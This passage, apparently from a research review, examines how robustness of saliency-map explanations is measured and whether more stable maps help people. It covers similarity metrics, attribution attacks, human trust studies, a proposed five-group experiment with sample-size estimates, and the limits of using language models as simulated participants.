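The most common measure in attack experiments is top-k intersection. With $S$ and $T$ for the sets of top $k$ pixels in the two maps, it is

$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{k}$$

It takes no account of how far the other pixels moved.

Rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ pixels. Spearman's version, when no two pixels tie, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

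where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Kendall's version takes the share of pixel pairs that keep their order and subtracts the share that swap. Both run from −1 to 1, and both give every pixel equal weight. Thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can therefore change places and lower the correlation while the highlights stay put.

Structural similarity is a general measure for comparing images, which *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) applies to saliency maps. One divides both maps into small windows, scores each pair of windows $a$ and $b$ for brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results:

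$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average score, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used both rank correlation and structural similarity, but acknowledged that researchers were still actively studying how to quantify human visual perception.

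### A line and a lesion

Suppose a saliency map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide on a 224-by-224-pixel image. Hardly anyone would notice if the line moved one pixel to the right, but the top-k intersection would fall from 1 to 0 because the old and new lines share no pixels. It would fall by the same amount if the line moved to the opposite edge.

Suppose a map highlights 1,000 pixels, and 100 of them form a separate 10-by-10 patch over a small lesion. A slight change to the scan moves the patch onto healthy tissue and leaves the other 900 pixels in place. The top-k intersection is 0.9, which would count as very stable in most of the attack experiments described so far, but a clinician using the new map to choose a biopsy site could miss the lesion.

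The table gives the scores when highlighted pixels have a value of 1, all other pixels have a value of 0, and structural similarity uses 8-by-8-pixel windows.

| Measure | Line moves one pixel | Line moves across the image | Patch leaves the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation | about 0 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| Structural similarity | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98–0.99 |

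Structural similarity is high throughout because most of each map is blank, and two blank windows match perfectly. By all three measures, the dangerous change is smaller than the harmless one.

No general-purpose measure can fix the problem in the lesion example, because it doesn't account for which pixels matter to the clinician. A hospital could use test scans where radiologists have marked the lesion and count how many of its pixels stay highlighted. In the example, that count falls from 100 to 0. A pixel-level certificate also helps, because it identifies the pixels that will stay highlighted. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested how well maps from eight attribution methods located pneumonia or a collapsed lung, as well as their repeatability and other properties. Every method failed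 at least one test, and all did worse than networks trained to locate the abnormality.

### Scores that allow for small shifts

The line example has a more general remedy. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) draw a square window around each highlighted pixel, extending $w$ pixels in every direction. A highlight in one map counts as preserved if it falls inside any window from the other. Write $N_w(T)$ for all the pixels inside the windows around $T$. With $S$ from the original image and $T$ from the changed one, the two locality-sensitive scores are

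$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of old highlights with a new one nearby, and recall is the share of new highlights with an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the top-k intersection. With $w = 1$, the line that moves one pixel scores 1 and the line that moves across the image still scores 0.

For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues first replace each pixel's score with the average over its window. They prove that this averaging never increases the ordinary distance between two maps, so any upper limit on that distance still holds.

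The table shows how much the new scores changed the measured stability of Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks. The attack, by Ghorbani and colleagues, lowers the saliency scores of the top pixels.

| Images | Change to the image | $w$ | Top-k intersection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Attack | 1 | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Attack | 1 | 38% | 94% | 91% |
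| Flowers | Attack | 2 | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| ImageNet | Attack | 3 | 5% | 32% | 28% |
| ImageNet | Random noise | 3 | 31% | 85% | 85% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that attributions appear fragile because the measures are fragile. This is largely right for random noise, since most highlights on ImageNet stayed within three pixels of an original one. It is much less convincing for deliberate attacks, because around 70 percent of the highlights on ImageNet had no counterpart within three pixels after the attack, which shows that the attack had moved them.

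The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two models. When Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients maps from the adversarially trained model had a lower top-k intersection than those from the standard model (19 versus 26 percent) but a higher three-pixel recall (73 versus 71 percent).

A large window can also make the test too easy. The 3-by-3 windows around 100 highlighted pixels can cover up to 900 pixels, and an image of a handwritten digit has only 784, so two unrelated maps could score well. The problem is worse in Kamath and colleagues' variant, which spreads the highlights out by skipping any pixel too close to one already chosen. With $w = 3$ and 1,000 highlights, the windows cover between 31 and 95 percent of an ImageNet picture, so highlights placed at random would have a recall in that range. Spreading the highlights raised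 the recall for layer-wise relevance propagation from 25 to 75 percent under random noise, and chance could explain much of the increase.

The windows do not help with the lesion either. If the patch moves 20 pixels away from the lesion and lands far from the other highlights, the locality-sensitive scores are still 90 percent.

### Which differences people notice

Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey in which each question showed a photograph of a flower with two maps, typically one for the original image and one for an attacked or noisy version. People chose whether both, one or neither explained the image well. In two reported cases with attacked images, 70 and 81 percent of the answers agreed with the locality-sensitive score. With random noise, 94 percent agreed.

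These figures are weaker evidence than they look, and the survey mostly tests whether people find the maps plausible. It counts people as agreeing with the score even if they said the maps were dissimilar but both good, or preferred the attacked map. On one question, more than half of those counted as agreeing preferred the attacked map, so they had evidently seen a difference. The percentages also leave out anyone who thought neither map explained the image, and they could come from as few as 27 to 31 answers per question.

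It also appears to be the only experiment in which people compared a network's saliency maps before and after an attack. No study seems to have examined how much an attribution map must change before readers notice or decide differently. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks.

In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) studied maps that predict where people will look in a picture. Sixteen people each answered 8,400 questions about which of two maps looked more like a reference map. On 50 test images, linear correlation agreed with their choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best of ten standard measures reached 72 percent, and a neural network trained on people's answers reached 89 percent. People reported that the overlap of the most and least prominent regions mattered most,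 but they also considered the regions' compactness, number and shape, and whether the background was clean. Top-k intersection measures only the overlap of the most prominent regions.

*Structure-measure* (2017) similarly found that a score based on structure matched people's choices better than common alternatives for maps that separate an object from its background. Both kinds of map are much smoother than speckled gradient maps, so the results may not apply to gradient maps.

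The way software draws a map also affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks. Each image came with nine versions of its map, drawn with different thresholds or colour ranges, and people selected those that captured the object. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine when the highlights spilled over the object's edges and 2.4 when the highlights covered too little of it. A measure that matched these judgements would penalise a missing highlight more than an extra one. Top-k intersection cannot do this, because $k$ is fixed and every pixel that drops out of the top $k$ is replaced by another. People also accepted heat maps and contours more readily than masks when the highlights fitted the object fairly well, which a distance computed from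 the scores alone cannot reflect.

What people conclude from a map may depend less on how far it moved than on what they expected to see. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves. If $e$ is the map they see and $e_c$ is the average map that people draw for answer $c$, their belief that the model gave that answer is

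$$P(c \mid e) \propto P(c)\,\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c))\big]$$

where $P(c)$ is their belief without a map, sim is the cosine similarity and $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison counts.

Suppose people think "toaster" and "quill" equally likely before seeing the map, $\lambda$ is 10, and the map's similarity is 0.6 to the quill drawings and 0.4 to the toaster drawings. The odds for "quill" are then $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. If an attack lowers the similarities to 0.5 and 0.3, the odds stay the same, and so does people's conclusion. If it makes both 0.5, the odds are even and the map doesn't help people choose between the two.

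Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Cosine similarity predicted the answers somewhat better than the sum of absolute pixel differences. It can still be a poor measure for other maps, since it is also 0 for the line that moves one pixel. In the experiment, one of the two maps was always an average of many people's drawings, which is probably smooth enough that a one-pixel shift would change the similarity little.

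*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) also provides a little evidence from clinicians. Radiologists looked for collapsed lungs with two kinds of saliency map. Grad-CAM maps did not help them, while attention-based maps raised the share of collapsed lungs they found from 61 to 64 percent, or three more out of 135. If changing the method makes so little difference to radiologists, many of the smaller changes that stability measures record may not affect them at all.

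### When two inputs count as similar

The usual tests treat two images as similar if their pixel values are close, and often also require that they have the same label. Kiourti and colleagues object that the model may respond to such images very differently. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each value of an image, the model misclassified about half of the copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85 percent. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly, although the copies still resembled the original.

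These figures seem to come from a single small photograph of an aeroplane, so they may not be typical. Attacks like those of Ghorbani and colleagues also exclude any image whose label changes. But noise that changes the labels of half the images has probably also changed the model's output a good deal for the other half.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore require similar inputs to have similar outputs. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$, meaning its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The inputs similar to $x$ are

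$$S = \big\{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\; \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho\big\}$$

and output similarity-based robustness is the average distance between their maps and the map of $x$:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

Lower is better. Because this is an average, it does not limit what an attacker could do with the worst image in the set.

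Kiourti and colleagues produce the similar images with a generative adversarial network. One part, the generator, makes images from random numbers, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. They train a new generator for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image, so that the generator learns to make near-copies. Extra terms in its training control the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

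The published formula for the logit term does not match the definition. If the logit drops by $d$, the penalty is $\delta - d$ when $d$ is below $\delta$, and zero otherwise. This encourages a drop of at least $\delta$, whereas the definition allows a drop of at most $\delta$. The penalty may help the generator produce varied images instead of exact copies, but only the term for the predicted class keeps the logit from dropping too far.

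The limit is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues show images generated with $\delta = 5$. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148. The model's confidence could therefore fall from 99.9 to 87 percent and the outputs would still count as similar.

### Separating the method from the model

To test whether their measure depends on the model's quality, Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three image collections. On one of these, a set of chest X-rays, the accuracies were 94.5 and 76.5 percent. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked them differently for the two models. On CIFAR-10, it placed Integrated Gradients last for the accurate model and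 fourth for the inaccurate one.

A ranking that is consistent across models can still be wrong, because the formula for OSR does not adjust for the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 would make a method look ten times as robust without changing how its saliency map looks. A method could therefore do well on every model just because its scores are small. SmoothGrad, the second most robust method by this measure, also had the lowest fidelity, which led Kiourti and colleagues to ask whether robustness and fidelity conflict.

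Requiring similar outputs does not remove the model's influence on the score either. In the two-feature model of Yeh and colleagues, a small step in the input barely changes the output but switches the gradient from one feature to the other. The two inputs count as similar under the new definition, so the gradient scores poorly even though it describes the model correctly at both points.

A measure that separated the attribution method from the model would suit a researcher choosing one method for many models, but a clinician always uses the two together. If an invisible change to a slide moves the highlights and also shifts the model's output by more than $\delta$, OSR excludes that pair of slides, even though it is the kind of pair that worries the clinician.

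### When the model's reasons change

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) raise the opposite concern in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argue that a map should change whenever the model behaves differently, even if the label stays the same. In their example, a small network assigns some slightly altered points the same class as the original, although its internal values for them resemble those for the other class. A measure based on the input alone would count a change in the map for these points as a fault. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) repeats this criticism.

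Their alternative, relative representation stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the model's internal values $L$:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{g(x) - g(x')}{g(x)}\right\|}{\left\|\dfrac{L(x) - L(x')}{L(x)}\right\|}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same label, and a lower value means a more stable map. (A companion measure, which divides by the change in the output scores instead, is the output-side instability on which adversarial training did badly.) On three tabular datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most stable of seven methods by these measures.

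The same argument counts against OSR. Suppose a model predicts cancer with the same logit for two nearly identical X-rays, but relies on the tumour in one and on a faint mark in the other. The X-rays count as similar, so a saliency method that reveals this difference gets a worse score than one that hides it.

Dividing by the internal change can make an unstable map look acceptable, because internal values can change without affecting the prediction and still increase the denominator. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a change that disturbs the internal values as well as the map.

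A map that changes when the model relies on different features is useful to an engineer looking for watermarks. A clinician with two identical-looking slides whose maps differ still does not know where to take the biopsy, but has learned that the model may be unreliable on this patient.

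## Whether people perform better with more robust maps

One could test whether robust maps help people by giving one group maps that resist small changes, giving another group maps that do not, and comparing how well the groups perform. Hardly anyone has run an experiment like this. Some researchers have varied how robust the maps were but asked people only for their opinions. Others have measured people's performance, but with maps that differed in much more than robustness.

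### Ratings of maps from more robust networks

The most direct evidence is a survey in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students who had at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with three maps, one from each of three networks: an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network, and an adversarially trained network with feature-map smoothing, which blurs values inside the network. The 60 maps appeared in random order, and the students did not know which network had produced each map.

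The students rated their agreement with two statements about each map on a five-point scale: that the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision (sufficiency), and that it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three kinds of map side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
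| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point, which is a lot on a scale this short. Smoothing added a third of a point for sufficiency but only 0.06 for trust. Bhusal and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the 0.06 difference. Such a small p-value is hard to reconcile with ratings that had a standard deviation of about 1, unless most students gave both maps the same score. Even the highest averages were only just above the middle of the scale.

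These ratings do not show that anyone would make better decisions with the maps. The students had no task with a right answer, such as predicting the network's output or spotting its mistakes. Their trust also rose as the networks got worse at classifying ordinary images, on which the two adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors as the ordinary network. These two networks did resist attacks much better, which might justify more trust, but the students could not have learned that from the maps.

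The students also saw only one version of each image, so they never saw a map change and must have been judging how the maps looked. Their comments support this, as they were about plausibility. The students called the ordinary maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object.

The automated scores do not explain the ratings well either. The order of the ratings matches input-side stability, but the ordinary network, which the students rated lowest, had the best output-side stability. Faithfulness hardly differed among the three networks. On a test that removes the most important pixels and fills the gaps with plausible values (higher is better), they scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10.

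Research on how people work with machines separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that whether reliance is appropriate also depends on whether the advice is right. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded how often people relied on a model, instead of asking how much they trusted it. Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to differ for the prediction to change. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance, while those that gave a single value did not. The increase disappeared when key features were hidden from participants. More reliance is good only if the model is right, so a study of robust maps would also have to measure whether people's decisions were correct.

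### Plain gradients against SmoothGrad

An experiment by Colin and colleagues indirectly tests whether more robust maps help people. It measured people's performance with both plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps, which are often, but not always, more stable. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's answers, averaged over three rounds, and the Utility score, where 1 means the maps made no difference.

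| Task | No maps | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Utility, plain | Utility, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

SmoothGrad did better on the dogs, the same on the leaves and worse on the foxes. The difference on the foxes could easily be chance, while the one on the dogs is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Each group had about 30 people who made 21 predictions each, so the margin of error is around 7 points even if each person's answers are only weakly correlated. Colin and colleagues compared each method with the group without maps and did not report a direct test between the methods.

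Much of SmoothGrad's advantage on the dogs was that people learned faster. After the first five examples, people who had studied SmoothGrad maps were right 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the plain gradient. By the third round the figures were 78.0 and 73.3 percent.

This can't be credited to stability, because the two maps also look different. Colin and colleagues suggest that the plain gradient breaks a large important region into many small specks, so people cannot easily tell whether the model relies on the whole region or on some combination of details. SmoothGrad joins the specks. This helps when the model relies on something coarse, such as snow, but not when it relies on the veins or edges of a leaf, which the plain gradient already shows clearly. SmoothGrad also describes a blurred version of the model instead of the model itself. Nobody in the experiment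 saw an attacked image, so the maps' resistance to attack could not have affected the results.

A simple control could separate the effect of stability from that of appearance. Adding the same pattern of specks to every SmoothGrad map would make the maps look noisy without changing the distance between any two of them. If people did as badly with these maps as with plain gradients, SmoothGrad's benefit would have to come from its appearance.

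### How much inconsistency people tolerate

Stability might still matter because people stop believing explanations that keep changing. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) explored this in interviews with 20 learning scientists, five of them in a pilot. The explanations were short lists of reasons for thinking a student was struggling or doing well.

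The scientists considered consistency important, especially for decisions that affect many people. On average, they rated its importance 3.66 out of 5 for a tutor with one student, 4.53 for a teacher planning help for groups, and 4.8 for a principal allocating a school's resources. But they rated the other qualities of explanations, such as being easy to act on, only about 0.1 lower on average.

The 15 scientists in the main study then imagined that they were teaching a large course and getting advice about three students. The advice came from two human teaching assistants in one part of the interview and from two models in the other. The models had the same architecture and the same 96.65 percent accuracy. The two advisers made the same prediction for two of the students, with slightly different reasons for one and completely different reasons for the other. For the third student, both their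 predictions and their reasons differed.

As the disagreement grew, the scientists' trust in the assistants stayed about the same, but their trust in the models fell. It fell considerably once the models' reasons were completely different, even though the models still agreed on the prediction. All 15 scientists found it believable that two assistants would agree that a student was struggling but disagree about why. Three could not imagine two models with the same architecture doing this.

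This is some evidence that unstable explanations reduce users' trust in a model, but the group was small and the cases were imaginary. The disagreement was also between two models, whereas fragile saliency maps disagree when one model is given two nearly identical images. That might bother people even more, but the interviews did not cover it.

The scientists may have been right to lose trust. In a separate experiment, Swamy trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate but could give very different explanations, so users have good reason to doubt such explanations. Adversarial training reduced this variation in some courses without lowering accuracy. In one course, it also reduced the share of features that the explanations marked as important from 18 to 5 percent. The scientists did not see these more consistent explanations,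 so we do not know whether they would have trusted them more or used them better.

The scientists also sometimes planned to help a student based on a model's reasons, even after saying that they did not trust that model.

Visible inconsistency can even protect people from relying on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used answers from a language model, some of which were wrong. Explanations made people rely more on the wrong answers, but contradictions within an explanation seemed to reduce this effect. The researchers could not test contradictions in explanations of correct answers, which might lead people to reject those answers too. If the result carries over to saliency maps, a method that makes the map more stable without improving the model could remove a useful warning.

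### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can mislead people even when nobody has altered the input. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who rewrites only the explanation, leaving the question and the AI's wrong answer unchanged. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

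In about 65 percent of cases, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 when the answer was wrong and 4.59 when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones, so they could often tell when an answer was wrong.

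People trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The most persuasive explanations tended to sound like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

The near-equal trust scores somewhat overstate the danger. They leave out everyone who relied on something other than the explanation, and across all cases people rated right answers almost 0.4 points higher for trust than wrong ones. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. They did not include wrong answers without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the trust came from the explanations. Like the 65 graduate students, these people reported their trust instead of making a decision.

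Even so, the experiment points to a harm that certificates for input changes do not address. These certificates don't protect against someone altering the software that displays the map, and they still hold when the model is wrong but highlights a sensible-looking region. Written explanations can include arguments and cited evidence, which saliency maps can't, so the effect may not be the same size for maps. But Müller reported that well-placed highlights can also lead people to accept a wrong answer.

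### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have measured how well people perform a task with certified maps. Searches of preprints in late 2026 found no such study, though one could exist in a medical journal they did not cover. The closest work is by Anani and colleagues, who argue that certified maps could reduce the risk of misleading explanations in medicine, but they evaluated their maps only with automated scores. Sarpong and Commey treat as open the broader question of whether explanations that satisfy mathematical axioms are any more useful to people.

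The experiment would need five groups of people, each with a different kind of map.

| Group | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| No map | Whether maps help at all |
| Uninformative map | Whether the benefit comes from what the map shows or just from paying more attention |
| Plain map | How much an attack harms people when nothing protects the map |
| Smoothed map | Whether simple averaging gives enough protection |
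| Certified map | Whether certification adds anything to averaging |

Half of each group would study ordinary images and the other half attacked ones. The procedure of Colin and colleagues suits this because people see maps only while they study the examples. The attack would apply only to those examples, moving the highlights without changing the model's answer. If people learned the wrong rule from the altered maps, their predictions would get worse. The attack should make no difference in the group without maps, so that group would provide a check that the attack is invisible.

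The leaf task would be a better choice than the dog task. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad helped people equally with the leaves on ordinary images, so a gap in performance that appeared only under attack would probably come from the maps' stability rather than their appearance. The fox task would be useless because the maps didn't help people with it, so an attack would have no benefit to remove.

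The last three groups should all use the same attribution method. The plain gradient is a poor candidate, since almost none of its pixels can be certified at the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces many more certified pixels, but a pilot would first have to show that it helps people with the leaves. All the maps should also use the same colours, because Zhao and colleagues found that the way software draws a map affects how people judge it. A certified map has only three colours, for important, unimportant and uncertain pixels.

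Choosing the size of the attack is harder. The certificates of Anani and colleagues cover only very small changes. An attack within that limit would test the guarantee, but it might barely change even the plain map, and then the certificate would protect people from very little. A larger attack that is still invisible would be a more realistic danger. The certificate would not cover it, so the experiment would show whether certified maps stay stable anyway. Either way, the attacker should design a separate attack for each kind of map, because an attack on the plain map may not work on the others.

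A second task would measure appropriate reliance. People would see an image, the model's answer and a map, and decide whether to accept the answer. If the model were wrong half the time, a suitable score would be

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{accept} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{reject} \mid \text{model wrong})\big]$$

Someone who accepts every answer gets an $R$ of 0.5, and so does someone who rejects every answer. Suppose a map raises acceptance from 60 to 80 percent for both right and wrong answers. People now rely on the model more, but $R$ stays at 0.5 because they are no better at telling when it is wrong. This task needs people who can sometimes spot a mistake themselves, such as medical students reading X-rays. Most lay people could not spot mistakes with the leaves.

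### How many people it would take

Suppose people predict the model correctly 65 percent of the time with one map and 60 percent with another, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of judgements for each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2275 + 0.24)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}470$$

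The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection.

This formula assumes that all the judgements are independent, but some people are better at the task than others, so 30 answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of 30 people. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person makes $m$ judgements, the total must grow by a factor of

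$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45$$

for 30 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05. That gives about 3,600 judgements, or 120 people per group. With five kinds of map and two kinds of image, the prediction task would need 1,200 people.

Several assumptions could change this number.

- If the correlation were 0.10, each group would need about 190 people.
- If accuracy were 85 and 80 percent, close to what people achieved with maps on the leaves, about 75 people would be enough.
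- If the researchers made four separate comparisons and divided the 5 percent risk among them, they would need about 170.
- To show that an attack costs people 5 points more with a plain map than with a certified one, they would need about 240, because this compares four groups instead of two.

The experiment is easily feasible with lay participants. Colin and colleagues paid each person $1.40 for 21 predictions. At that rate, 1,200 people making 30 each would cost about $2,400, though the real cost might be several times higher. People in the study by Zhao and colleagues took about an hour to judge 60 maps, which is slower but suggests that 30 judgements are a reasonable request. Recruiting clinicians would be far more expensive.

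By the same calculation, a study with 30 people per group and 21 judgements each can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The results of Colin and colleagues therefore don't rule out a smaller benefit or harm from smoother maps.

### Why language models cannot yet replace the participants

Showing the maps to AI models and asking them to respond as people would would cost much less than a study with people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), the most relevant test of this idea, compares 14 models that can read both images and text with the human results of five studies of explanations. How well the models ranked the explanations depended on the model and the task. The simulated ranking is sure to be right only if the model's errors are small compared with the true difference between the explanations, so when that difference is 5 points, even small errors could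 reverse the ranking.

A simulated participant may also succeed without using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a test in which language models play the user and try to predict a text classifier's answers, but it said that this does not replace studies with real people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the test. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 percent when they were given the class names but no explanations or examples, so they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

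Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that gave the simulator only the real class for each label. It outperformed every genuine explanation of the same kind, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

They tested only fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, and today's best models are far more capable. But greater ability could make a model less like a human participant. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and two language models to predict another model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations helped all of them. The weaker language model improved by about 30 percentage points. The stronger one improved by only about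 15 because it was already better without explanations. The measured usefulness of the same explanation therefore depends on which model the researcher picks to make the predictions.

Language models also simulated people poorly in two studies outside explanation research. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o could not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning of questions, models' answers differed notably from people's, even for a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. The paper recommends checking simulated answers against human ones for every new use, which for attacked saliency maps would mean running the experiment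 that the simulation was meant to replace.

Attacked images pose a further problem because they may affect people and AI models differently. A person cannot see the attack, so it can affect them only through the map. An AI model also processes the image with a neural network, so the same invisible change might affect how it interprets the image itself.

Language models could still help to prepare the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using them to test a study's design before people take part, for example by finding questions that participants might misread. The instructions for reading a three-colour certified map would be worth testing first.

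## Proposed next steps and the part of the gap each would close

Few of the next steps that researchers propose for robust saliency maps involve an experiment with people. Most would improve stability, reduce the computation it requires, or extend it to transformers and language models. Sarpong and Commey, for example, list tighter certificates among the field's open problems. Tighter certificates would help clinicians, because current ones cover only changes much smaller than those a person could fail to notice, but they would not make the highlights more informative. Other proposals tie the guarantee or the map to something a person has specified, such as which features are irrelevant or which question the map should answer. These seem more likely to make maps useful.

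### Stability from a larger learning rate

Penalising curvature during training makes gradient maps more stable, but the penalty needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) get a similar effect by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights.

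A model with one weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$ shows why this might work. The loss has curvature $s$ and slope $sw$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w - \eta s w = (1 - \eta s)\,w$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if the curvature $s$ is below $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, training can settle in a valley with a curvature of up to 200. With $\eta = 0.1$, it bounces out of any valley with a curvature above 20, so a large learning rate favours flat valleys.

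These valleys are flat with respect to the weights, whereas map stability depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change to the image affects that layer as a small change to its weights would. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate leads to lower expected input curvature if training has nearly converged, the loss is smooth, and a ratio linking the two kinds of curvature does not fall as the learning rate rises. Most of their tests used ReLU networks, which are not smooth in this sense, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem also concerns an expected value, so it does not certify any particular map.

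The experiments used a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNette. The sensitivity score is the largest change an attack could make to the gradient map's direction, minus a penalty for changing the output. It runs from 0 to about 2.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, transformer | Sensitivity, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
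| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

If one ignores the penalty, a score of 0.61 means the attack turned the map by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The large learning rate matched the explicit penalty on stability and nearly did on accuracy, using about a quarter of the compute. The most stable ResNet-50 was right 10 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

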